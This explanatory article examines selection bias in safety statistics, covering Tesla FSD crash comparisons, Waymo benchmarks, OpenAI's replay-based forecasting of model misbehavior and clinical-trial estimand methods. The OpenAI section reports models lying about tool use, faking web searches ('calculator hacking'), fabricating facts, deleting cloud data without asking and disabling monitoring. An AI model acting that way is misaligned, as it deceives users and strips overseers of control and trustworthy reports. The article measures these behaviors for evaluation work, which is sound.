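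Tesla then lowered the required safety score in steps. By January 2022 nearly 60,000 vehicles had the software, InsideEVs (2022) reported. *Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement* (Loveday, 2022) put the minimum score at about 91 that June. In September Tesla lowered it to 80 and added 60,000 owners, for a total of more than 160,000, according to InsideEVs. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America* (Reuters, 2022) reported that on November 24 Tesla dropped the score requirement and opened the program to anyone in North America who had bought the software. Musk had earlier considered excluding buyers who scored below 60, according to Fortune (2021), but Tesla set no such limit in November.

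This gate selected people on almost the same outcome that Tesla later reported. Tesla's current formula, in Tesla's *Safety Score*, gives an idea of how strong the selection could be:

score = 118.8 − 57.4 × predicted collisions per million miles

A score of 100 corresponds to 0.33 collisions per million miles, a score of 80 to 0.68, and a score of 60 to 1.02. A driver who scores 80 should therefore crash about twice as often as one who scores 100, and a driver who scores 60 about three times as often. The 2021 formula used different measurements, so these ratios are only a guide. They also describe driving without FSD. Tesla selected people before they had tried FSD, whereas the investigators in the heart-drug run-ins selected people who had already tried the drug.

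The real gap between the first testers and later ones was probably smaller. Owners could qualify after only 100 miles of driving, so some of the 1,000 had been lucky with traffic, and others may have driven unusually gently until they got in. Some owners complained that they lost points for driving cautiously. Musk promised to refine the score "until it is an extremely good predictor of crash probability", which suggests that it did not yet predict crashes that well.

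Tesla was also updating the software while it loosened its admission requirements, with seven updates in the last quarter of 2021 alone, so a change in the overall crash rate could have come from the new software or the looser requirements.

### Suspensions for inattention

Tesla was removing testers before it had a score. In March 2021, CleanTechnica's *Hey, NTSB, Where's The Evidence Tesla's FSD Beta Is Dangerous?* (2021) reported that, according to Musk, some testers had lost access for not paying attention. That October, as the first wave arrived, Tesla warned owners that it would remove them for repeated improper use (John, 2021).

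At first, suspended drivers had to wait for a software update to clear their strikes. In December 2022 Tesla replaced this with a two-week suspension after five forced disengagements, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta Strikeouts Now Last 2 Weeks* (2023). Strikes from anyone who drives the car count towards the five. A year later Tesla extended suspensions to Autopilot's steering feature as part of a safety recall, The Autopian reported. Suspensions can now be shorter. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes an owner who was annoyed that he still had to pay for his subscription while suspended.

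Unlike someone banned from a chatbot, a suspended Tesla driver usually stays in the company's data, driving the same car by hand. Tesla records any crash they then have under manual driving, so the suspension lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual rate that Tesla compares it with.

Suppose 900 attentive drivers average 0.4 crashes per million miles and 100 inattentive ones average 2, whether or not FSD is on. Everyone drives the same distance, half of it with FSD. Both FSD and manual driving then have 0.56 crashes per million miles. If Tesla permanently suspended the inattentive drivers, FSD's rate would fall to 0.40 and the manual rate would rise to 0.69, so FSD would look 1.7 times as safe as manual driving despite having no effect. If each inattentive driver instead lost FSD for two weeks a year, the difference would be only about 2%. Short suspensions therefore distort the statistics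 very little, unless many suspended drivers never turn FSD back on.

### Drivers who switch the system off

Tesla's admission rules stopped being a source of bias for new testers in November 2022, but drivers still decide every day which miles to drive with FSD. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) argues that they tend to use it for "easier" ones. Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, cites reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers.

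This can produce a large error even if every driver is equally good. Suppose a group of owners drives 9 million easy miles, with one crash per million, and 1 million hard miles, with 10 crashes per million, and that FSD does not change either rate. The owners use FSD for 8 million of the easy miles and drive the rest themselves.

| | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
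| FSD | 8 million | 8 | 1.0 |
| Manual | 2 million | 11 | 5.5 |

FSD looks 5.5 times as safe as manual driving. Comparing each driver only with themselves wouldn't help, because the difference is in the miles.

Tesla acknowledges the problem in *Article 39*, a set of studies it prepared for European regulators. It notes that traffic, weather, time of day and driving difficulty may affect when people use FSD, "introducing potential selection effects". Tesla could not adjust for any of these across its fleet, but it divided crashes by type of road. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. The manually driven Teslas have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

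| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles | Manual ÷ FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.8 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 2.5 |

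Overall, manually driven Teslas had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as Teslas using FSD. But people used FSD more on highways, which are safer per mile than local roads. Over the same number of miles and the same mix of roads as FSD, manually driven Teslas would have had about 753 major collisions, compared with FSD's 382, which reduces the ratio to 2.0.

Some of the remaining gap may be real, and some must come from differences within each type of road. The comparison also limits the FSD group to cars with Tesla's newer hardware, while the manual group includes older cars and owners who never bought FSD.

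Tesla avoided that last problem in a study of lane changes by limiting both groups to cars with the newer hardware whose owners had enabled FSD. The study found 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD. The software alone probably doesn't explain this difference, since FSD cut minor collisions by only about half in driving generally. Drivers may be making the awkward lane changes themselves.

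The trend is better evidence for Tesla. On urban collector roads, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% from 2024 to 2025, while the manual rate barely changed. FSD's total mileage grew about 4.5-fold over the same period. A program that grows that fast normally admits less careful drivers, so driver selection is unlikely to explain the fall. Drivers may still have become more selective about when they used FSD, though its share of miles on these roads rose. In the first half of 2024, FSD's rate there was slightly higher than the manual rate (0.92 v. 0.78), but with only 30 collisions the difference could easily have been chance.

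### Five seconds or thirty

When a driver sees trouble, turns FSD off and crashes, Tesla counts the crash against FSD if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Its reason is that drivers need time to notice a hazard and take control.

US rules require carmakers to report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a driver-assistance system switching off. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, so a five-second window probably misses some crashes that FSD helped cause. The 14-day limit in the rofecoxib trials raised the same concern.

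A 30-second window may also include crashes that FSD didn't cause. At 60 miles an hour, a car covers half a mile in that time. A driver who turns FSD off before a difficult junction and crashes there 20 seconds later may have crashed through human error alone. The federal rule is meant to gather reports for investigators to examine, not to assign blame.

The five-second window alone probably doesn't explain Tesla's result. Closing the remaining twofold gap in the 2025 data would require moving about 350 major collisions from the manual count to the FSD count. That is nearly as many as Tesla counted in all FSD driving, and they would all have to have happened between five and 30 seconds after drivers switched FSD off. Tesla could settle this by publishing the counts for 10, 20 and 30 seconds.

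### From "not one accident" to seven times safer

Tesla's early safety claims did not include a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. In January 2022 the investor Ross Gerber tweeted that there had not been one accident or injury since the FSD test began, and Musk replied, "Correct." The Columbian later reported that crash data showed otherwise. Two months before the tweet, an owner had told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in an anonymous complaint that a Model Y using FSD had turned into the wrong lane and another vehicle had hit it, according to Fox Business' *NHTSA investigating first report of Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' crash*.

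Even if the claim of no serious crashes was true, it might have been weak evidence of safety. Manually driven Teslas had about one major collision every 2 million miles in 2025. At that rate, a program that had covered 2 million miles would have had about a 37% chance of having no major collisions. InsideEVs' *Musk*, which reported the claim, gave much of the credit to testers who were being extra careful.

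In 2023 Tesla reported one airbag crash for every 3.2 million miles driven with FSD, against a US average of one every 600,000 miles, according to InsideEVs' *Check Out Tesla's FSD Beta Crash Stats*. About 400,000 people had the software by then. If the figure covered the whole program, some of the miles came from drivers who had met the Safety Score requirement.

Tesla's safety claims then grew. In July 2025 its chief financial officer described a car on FSD as ten times safer. A November 2025 report claimed seven times fewer major collisions than the US average, and in February 2026 Tesla updated its count to 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

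In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of these figures, with comments from 11 traffic-safety researchers. It found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. Tesla's advantage, for FSD and Autopilot combined, fell from tenfold to about threefold.

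Tesla removed Autopilot from the figures in November 2025 but kept the tow-away comparison. If that comparison exaggerates the sevenfold claim by the same factor of three, the corrected figure would be a little more than twofold.

Benedetti cautioned that FSD isn't really three times safer than the average driver, because the comparison has other flaws. One is that Teslas are newer, averaging 4.1 years old compared with 12.8 for US vehicles, and newer cars of every brand are more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking.

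Koopman's comparison avoids the tow-away problem and most of the age problem. He divides Tesla's figure of 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD by the 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The result is 1.8, instead of the 5.9 that Tesla gets against the US average. These appear to be highway figures, and Tesla's later highway data also give 1.8. Koopman doesn't accept 1.8 as an estimate of FSD's benefit, because the easy miles and the five-second rule affect it too. He thinks a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving.

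Only some of these problems are due to selection.

| Problem | Type | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Score gate, until November 2022 | Selection of drivers | Lowers FSD's early crash rate |
| Suspensions | Selection of drivers | Lowers FSD's rate slightly |
| Switching FSD off on hard stretches | Selection of miles | Lowers FSD's rate and raises the manual rate |
| Few young people own Teslas | Selection of drivers | Lowers all of Tesla's rates |
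| Badly damaged cars can't transmit data | Selection of crashes | Lowers all of Tesla's rates |
| Airbag crashes compared with tow-away crashes | Mismatched definitions | Exaggerates the advantage about threefold |
| New cars compared with old ones | Unsuitable comparison group | Exaggerates the advantage |
| Five-second window | Counting rule | Lowers FSD's rate |

Anyone with the federal data can correct for the mismatch between airbag-deployment crashes and tow-away crashes, as Benedetti did. The selection problems are harder to correct because doing so requires records that only Tesla has.

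### Tesla's reasons

Tesla defends its method on its website, saying it considered three federal sources and chose the one on tow-away crashes because their severity "most closely" matched its own major collisions. Of the other two, one was broader, but about 72% of its crashes involved only property damage, and the other covered only deaths. Tesla's reasoning is sound enough for choosing a database, but Reuters pointed out that the one it chose also records whether airbags went off, so a closer match was available.

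Tesla also says it kept adjustments to a minimum because any adjustment can introduce "noise and bias". It admits that its estimate of the US average may be too high or too low, partly because many crashes go unreported to the police. It considers the comparison within its own fleet the most valid and treats the national average only as supporting evidence.

Tesla is right to prefer the comparison within its fleet. Its argument against adjusting that comparison is weaker, because the unadjusted version also makes an assumption. It assumes that FSD and manual miles are driven in equally risky conditions, which Tesla's own data by road type contradict.

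### Adjusting Autopilot's crash rate from outside

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) tried to correct Tesla's figures without access to its records, using the company's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021. In those reports, Teslas using Autopilot averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile than those using only active safety features.

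Drivers used Autopilot mainly on highways. In a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles an hour, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. He also used a national study of 3,500 drivers, who drove 28% of their miles on freeways and crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads.

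If r is the reported crash rate, p the share of miles on freeways and k the ratio of the crash rate on other roads to the rate on freeways, the rate on the national mix of roads is

r × (0.28 + 0.72k) / (p + (1 − p)k).

For the first quarter of 2021, this adjustment raises Autopilot's rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The rate with active safety features alone rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because those miles were already close to the national mix. Over all 11 quarters, Autopilot's advantage shrinks from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters its crash rate is slightly higher.

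Goodall then adjusted for age. A survey found that under 1% of Tesla owners were 16 to 24, an age group that makes up 12% of US drivers and crashes about twice as often as average. If Tesla drivers had the same mix of ages as US drivers, their crash rates would be about 11% higher. The adjustment affects comparisons with the public, but not the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because Goodall had to assume that the same owners drove in both modes.

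The road adjustment depends heavily on k, which Goodall had to take from data on other drivers. He chose the national study's severe and police-reportable crashes as the closest match to Tesla's unclear definition of a crash. Other choices give very different results in the same formula.

| Source of k | k | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| National study, airbag crashes only | 0.9 | 47% lower |
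| National study, severe and police-reportable crashes | 2.0 | 10% lower |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, 2025 | 3.5 | 34% higher |

None of the three is clearly right. The first rests on only about nine crashes. The last comes from newer cars and uses a different definition of a highway, so it isn't good evidence that Autopilot was dangerous. The MIT study followed only 28 vehicles, mostly around Boston. Goodall's main conclusion, that road type could explain much of Autopilot's apparent advantage, seems sound. The 10% figure is much less certain, and Tesla could have replaced the borrowed ratio with its own.

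### Waymo's matched benchmark

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, tailors its comparison with human drivers to the places where it operates. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, used police-reported crashes and mileage data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to calculate human crash rates for several urban areas. They counted only passenger vehicles in traffic, and separated the data by road type (freeway or surface street), crash type and severity. According to Reuters, Waymo also adjusts for the neighborhoods its taxis drive through, and compares its airbag-deployment crashes with human drivers' crashes of the same kind.

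The matching is possible partly because Waymo knows exactly where its cars have been. Its cars also have no driver who can take over for the hard part of a trip, which largely removes one of Tesla's filters. Waymo still chooses its cities, and a good record in Phoenix doesn't establish how its cars would do on icy roads in Minnesota. But it compares its taxis with people driving in the same places, as it claims to. Koopman cites Waymo's figure of 79% fewer crashes with airbag deployment than human drivers.

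A careless comparison can also make Tesla look worse than it is. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for ordinary drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. But Tesla's studies count a minor collision only if the change in speed is at least 8 km/h (about 5 miles an hour), and two of the robotaxis backed into objects at 1 and 2 miles an hour. The fourfold gap therefore compares crashes defined in different ways, as Tesla's tow-away comparison does, but here the mismatch is biased against Tesla.

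### What adjustment can't repair

Outsiders can adjust for road type or driver age if they know how the miles and drivers are divided among those categories, but not for glare, heavy rain or confusing junctions if the published totals don't separate them. If drivers never use FSD in snowstorms, even Tesla can't adjust for snowstorms, because it has no FSD miles in those conditions.

Adjustment also can't correct unreliable counts. In January 2023 Tesla revised its past crash rates, saying it had found duplicates and events in which no airbag or similar restraint had deployed. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compared the old figures with the new ones. Autopilot's rate fell by an average of only 3.6%, but the comparison group changed a lot. Tesla now combined manual driving with and without active safety features, which it had previously reported separately.

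Tesla's combined crash rate for driving without Autopilot should lie between the two older rates it merged, for driving with and without active safety features, but in eight of 11 quarters it was higher than both. Overall it stayed close to the old rate for driving without active safety features, although automatic emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. In the old figures for the first quarter of 2021, Teslas with active safety features crashed about twice as often as those on Autopilot. In the new figures for that quarter, cars not using Autopilot crashed 4.7 times as often as those using it. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data, but could not tell which was right without more information from Tesla.

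Tesla has since become somewhat more open. Its European studies give the miles and collisions behind each rate, and it says it spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. But in the United States, it withholds the details of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, and Gioino notes that no other company does so to the same extent.

Drivers choose which miles to drive with FSD, and Tesla could reduce the effect of that choice by changing what it counts. On every trip where the driver turned FSD on, it would count all miles and crashes from that moment until the car was parked, even if the driver had switched FSD off before then. The count would then include the hard stretches where drivers switched FSD off, just as an intention-to-treat analysis includes patients who stop taking their pills. It would still omit trips on which the driver never turned FSD on, and those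 may include the worst weather.

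## OpenAI's replay of past conversations on new models

In June 2026 OpenAI described deployment simulation, a method that replays past conversations on an unreleased model and counts the bad replies. It is meant to forecast how often the model will misbehave in public use, without relying on a small group of early users. A chatbot developer can approximately rerun past use because it has records of what people typed, whereas Tesla can't send a new version of FSD back through last month's traffic to see whether it would have crashed less.

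*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out the steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that came after each one.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior and add any to the list of behaviors to track.
4. Have another AI model grade each reply for every behavior on the list. The share of replies that show a behavior is the forecast for it.
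5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

### Changing the model but not the users

A violation rate depends on both what people ask and how the model answers. Suppose 2% of conversations are risky, and the old model gives a bad reply in 5% of those and 0.05% of the rest. Its overall rate is 149 bad replies per 100,000 conversations. The new model gives bad replies 20% more often in both kinds of conversation, but around its release the developer bans some misusers, and the risky share falls to 1%. The new model's rate in public use is 119, so it looks better than the old one. Replaying the old conversations on the new model gives a rate of 179, which shows that it is worse.

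This is a same-cohort comparison with conversations in place of people. Unlike METR's ten returning developers, the conversations can't change between the two rounds.

The replay leaves out how users react to the new model. If the new model refuses a request, the user might rephrase it three times and succeed, but the replay stops after one reply. The earlier part of the conversation also contains the old model's answers, which may have influenced what the user asked next. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

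### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 behaviors, from hateful content to lying about the results of a web search.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and, on April 20, registered the new forecasts that they published. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

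OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all the models is 1.5 times and that the worst errors can be roughly 10 times larger. An error of 1.5 times means a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. The table shows selected GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
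|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are impressive, but the last, for calculator hacking, is off by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that a replay would have revealed it before that model's release. The method can therefore reveal a behavior and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it will be.

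For GPT-5.4, assuming that each behavior would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2 gives about the same median error as the replay's 1.5 times, based on the published rates. The replay came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but on the researchers' main scoring rule it did no better overall than reusing the old rates.

The replay is more useful when a behavior's rate changes substantially. It predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate rose or fell by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which group a behavior belongs to, so a forecast of a big change could be a real warning, as with lying about tools, or the result of a fault in the simulation.

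For disallowed content, such as hate and sexual material, the forecast was too low for eight of the 11 behaviors and too high for two. This could be chance, but forecasts that tend to be too low would make a new model look safer than it is.

### Comparison with deliberately hard prompts

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, usually rely on "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts are good for finding weaknesses, but by design they overrepresent people who commit violations.

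The researchers compared the two methods on disallowed content over three successive releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave a bad reply in the test, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in nine out of 10 and the challenging prompts in seven.

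For six of nine behaviors, the replay also estimated GPT-5.4's actual rates more closely than the challenging prompts did. The researchers converted challenging-prompt scores into rates by fitting a line through the results of just three earlier models, so this was not a strong baseline. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in that calculation, and fixing it reduced the replay's advantage. They accept that the corrected result (p = 0.047) does not confirm their registered hypothesis. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones they made before release, were not statistically significantly more accurate than either alternative.

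### Faults in the simulation and changes in what users ask

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because people start asking for different things. To separate these causes, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. Any gap between that replay and the real rates must come from the simulation or from chance, because the model and the users are the same. The gap between the replays of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations shows the effect of the change in conversations.

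The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the simulation was inaccurate mainly because they generated replies with a different system from the one ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this. Tool use is harder to simulate accurately, because a web search in March may not return what it did in December.

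The change in conversations still mattered. For many behaviors, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from December 11 to January 31, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates from March 12 to 26. They now think using only the latest conversations might have worked better.

### A public substitute for outside auditors

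Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private conversations can replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 of these chats on each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data.

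That is surprisingly good for two- to three-year-old chats from volunteers who knew strangers might read them. It suggests that forecasts for common behaviors don't depend heavily on whose conversations the developer replays. But the WildChat replay correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behavior only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found much larger errors for behaviors connected with longer tasks and tool use, such as claiming to have finished work. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

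Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for finding serious misbehavior, and the two methods ranked those models in nearly the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They repeated the test with another judge and got almost the same order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. An outside auditor could easily use another company's model as the judge.

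### Who is missing from the replay

Deployment simulation avoids one of the main problems with early access, which is that approved users don't make all the kinds of requests that ordinary users do. When only about 20 approved companies could use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could still test it by replaying requests from ordinary ChatGPT users.

However, the replay has its own admission rule, which excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. Someone planning to misuse ChatGPT has a reason to opt out or use a temporary chat. Checking the forecasts after release can't reveal misuse in the excluded chats, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the real conversations. Even if people who opt out broke the rules ten times as often, neither the forecast nor the measured outcome would include their violations, and the median error would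 still be 1.5.

The paper doesn't state whether the sample includes conversations from accounts that OpenAI had since banned. Excluding them could considerably lower the measured violation rate. In the invented program with monthly bans, replaying the whole first month on an equally safe model gives 1.99 violations per 1,000 sessions. If the developer first deletes the conversations of the 50 misusers it banned at the end of that month, the rate falls to 1.50. Keeping those conversations would give the replay an advantage over an ordinary monthly rate, because a banned user's requests would remain in the test after the user was gone. OpenAI could clarify this in a sentence in its next system card.

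The method has a similar advantage with attrition. If someone gets bad advice and quits, the conversation can stay in the sample, and the grader doesn't need a survey response. But because the researchers sampled individual messages, a person who sent 10 messages and left counts for a hundredth as much as one who sent 1,000. The replay also stops at the model's reply, so the grader can't tell whether anyone followed the advice and came to harm.

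### Requests that nobody has made yet

Old conversations can't show what people will ask of a more capable model. Suppose no existing chatbot can break into a company's network, so hardly anyone asks. Then people learn that a new model can, and one conversation in 10,000 includes such a request. If the model helps half the time, it gives 5 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. The replay would have forecast close to zero, however many old conversations the developer used.

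Weighting the old conversations wouldn't help either, because it can't give more weight to requests that aren't in them. The conversations don't meet the condition statisticians call positivity, which is that every kind of case in the target population had some chance of being in the data.

The GPT-5.4 results are some evidence that users' requests change only modestly when one model replaces a similar one. The researchers warn against assuming this will hold when a model gains major new abilities. Developers are also most likely to restrict access to such models, so the method is weakest where early-access programs most need it.

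Replay can also miss very rare behaviors. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The samples from the three older models had about 200,000 conversations each, so a behavior that rare would appear once on average, and about 37% of samples would contain no examples. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would occur 100 times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations, but it would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

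The researchers suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for this in the calculation. This should help with rare failures that old requests can trigger, but not with new kinds of request. For those, OpenAI still needs people who try to break the model.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI was using the method before it published the June paper. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), it replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and estimated that 56 per 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies might break its harassment policy. This estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in practice because other safeguards also block some replies.

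In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave a harassment forecast of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85% lower than the forecast for GPT-5.5. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable because OpenAI had significantly changed its simulation in between. It expected Sol to produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. The changes also kept OpenAI from fairly checking the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future.

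For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed the same conversations on both the old and the new model and compared the results, so that faults affecting both simulations would largely cancel out. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad mental-health responses. These were the only significant changes in disallowed content, but its significance test would flag about one in ten unchanged behaviors by chance.

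Forecasts matched outcomes most closely for OpenAI's own staff. Replaying employees' coding sessions is harder because the model may delete files or send data, and OpenAI can't let an unreleased model do that on live systems. Instead, another model simulates the result of each action, using a copy of the code and a record of the original session. In the June paper, a GPT-5.4 judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the GPT-5.6 tests, which used a newer judge, this fell to 42%.

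OpenAI forecast from the replay that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. When OpenAI monitored employees' real use of Sol, it found increases "of similar magnitude". The match is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using an early version of Sol, so the forecast wasn't based purely on old requests.

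The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a forecast for employees' coding sessions but no separate one for ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI cautioned in July that forecasts from internal use are mainly a guide to risks inside the company. Its employees are probably even less like the people who would misuse a public release than the 20 approved companies were.

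## Study designs that correct the bias, worked through on one program

Replaying old conversations can show how often a new model gives bad replies. To find out what happens to the people who use it, a developer has to follow them over time, and some will quit or lose their accounts. Drug trials have the same problem with patients who stop treatment. ICH, an international council of drug regulators and companies, covers it in a guideline called *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). The FDA adopted the guideline in the United States as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

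Under the guideline, investigators should define the estimand first, then choose what data to collect and how to analyze them. A developer that starts with the data already in its logs reverses this order.

The guideline's main new term is "intercurrent event", an event after treatment starts that either changes what later measurements mean or prevents them from existing. Bans and quitting are both intercurrent events. Ignoring a survey isn't one, because it leaves a gap in the data without changing the person's use of the system. The developer has to decide what a ban means for its question, but a missing survey answer only has to be filled in or allowed for in the analysis.

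### Five ways to handle a ban

The table applies ICH's five strategies for intercurrent events to the invented program that admits 10,000 people, including 100 misusers, and bans half of the remaining misusers at the end of each month. As before, 25 of the 75 people banned by the third month have come back with new accounts.

| Strategy | What happens to a banned user's data | Question it answers | Third-month result |
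|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The count includes violations after the ban | How often do the people admitted break the rules, given that the developer bans some of them? | 1.50 per 1,000 sessions |
| Hypothetical | An estimate replaces what the ban prevented | How often would they break the rules if there were no bans? | 1.99 per 1,000 |
| Composite | The ban itself counts as a failure | What share of people end up banned? | 0.75% of people |
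| While on treatment | The count stops at the ban | How often do people break the rules before any ban? | 1.25 per 1,000 |
| Principal stratum | The analysis covers only people who would never be banned | How often do those people break the rules? | 1.00 per 1,000 |

The treatment-policy strategy is the closest to intention-to-treat analysis. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) explains that this strategy describes routine practice only if the intercurrent event also happens in routine practice. Bans usually meet this condition, because developers keep banning people after launch. An admission gate meets it only if the gate will stay. A rate that includes both the gate and the bans is therefore right for a product that will remain restricted, as Mythos 5.2 is now, but not for one about to open to everybody.

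Kahan and colleagues consider treatment policy one of the three strategies that need the fewest assumptions in a drug trial without missing data. For bans, it may be the hardest strategy to carry out, because the developer sees nothing after the ban unless it can link the person's accounts.

The hypothetical strategy requires specifying how the event would be avoided. "Nobody is banned" could mean the developer sends warnings instead, which might change how people behave. It could also mean the developer has published the model's weights and can't ban anyone. The figure of 1.99 applies to the second situation, provided misusers carry on as before.

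Medical researchers use this strategy. Mansournia and Altman (2016), in *Inverse probability weighting*, describe a breast cancer trial in which 619 of the 2,459 women assigned to tamoxifen switched to letrozole after early results favored it. The hazard ratio for death was 0.87 in favor of letrozole in the intention-to-treat analysis. It was 0.79 when the researchers stopped counting these women at the point they switched and weighted the others to compensate.

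A composite outcome that counts bans as bad outcomes can make better enforcement look like a worse result. If the developer caught all 100 misusers in the first month, the share of people banned would rise to 1% while violations fell. Kahan and colleagues also advise against a composite when the event can happen in only one of the groups being compared, and only people with access to a system can be banned from it. A composite works better for quitting. A developer could count a user as having had a bad outcome if they reported harm or closed their account because of it.

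The rate calculated from logs is normally the while-on-treatment rate. ICH recommends publishing it with information on when the intercurrent events happened. That timing matters here because a developer that bans people sooner will have a lower rate even if the same people join.

The principal-stratum figure assumes that the bans eventually catch every misuser and nobody else. It might interest a company that trusts its own staff and wants to know how often they will have problems. But nobody can identify the members of this stratum in advance, and ICH warns against confusing them with people who haven't had the intercurrent event, which here is a ban. The users still present in the third month include 25 misusers, so their rate is 1.25, not 1.00.

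### Weighting for dropout

Bans leave a record but quitting may not, so the developer has to use data on similar participants who stayed to infer what happened to those who quit.

Suppose 1,000 people start using a system, and 200 of them complain in the first week. Half of the complainers are later harmed, compared with 5% of the others. Half of the complainers and 90% of the others stay until the final survey.

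| | Complained | Did not complain | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Harmed | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Stayed | 100 | 720 | 820 |
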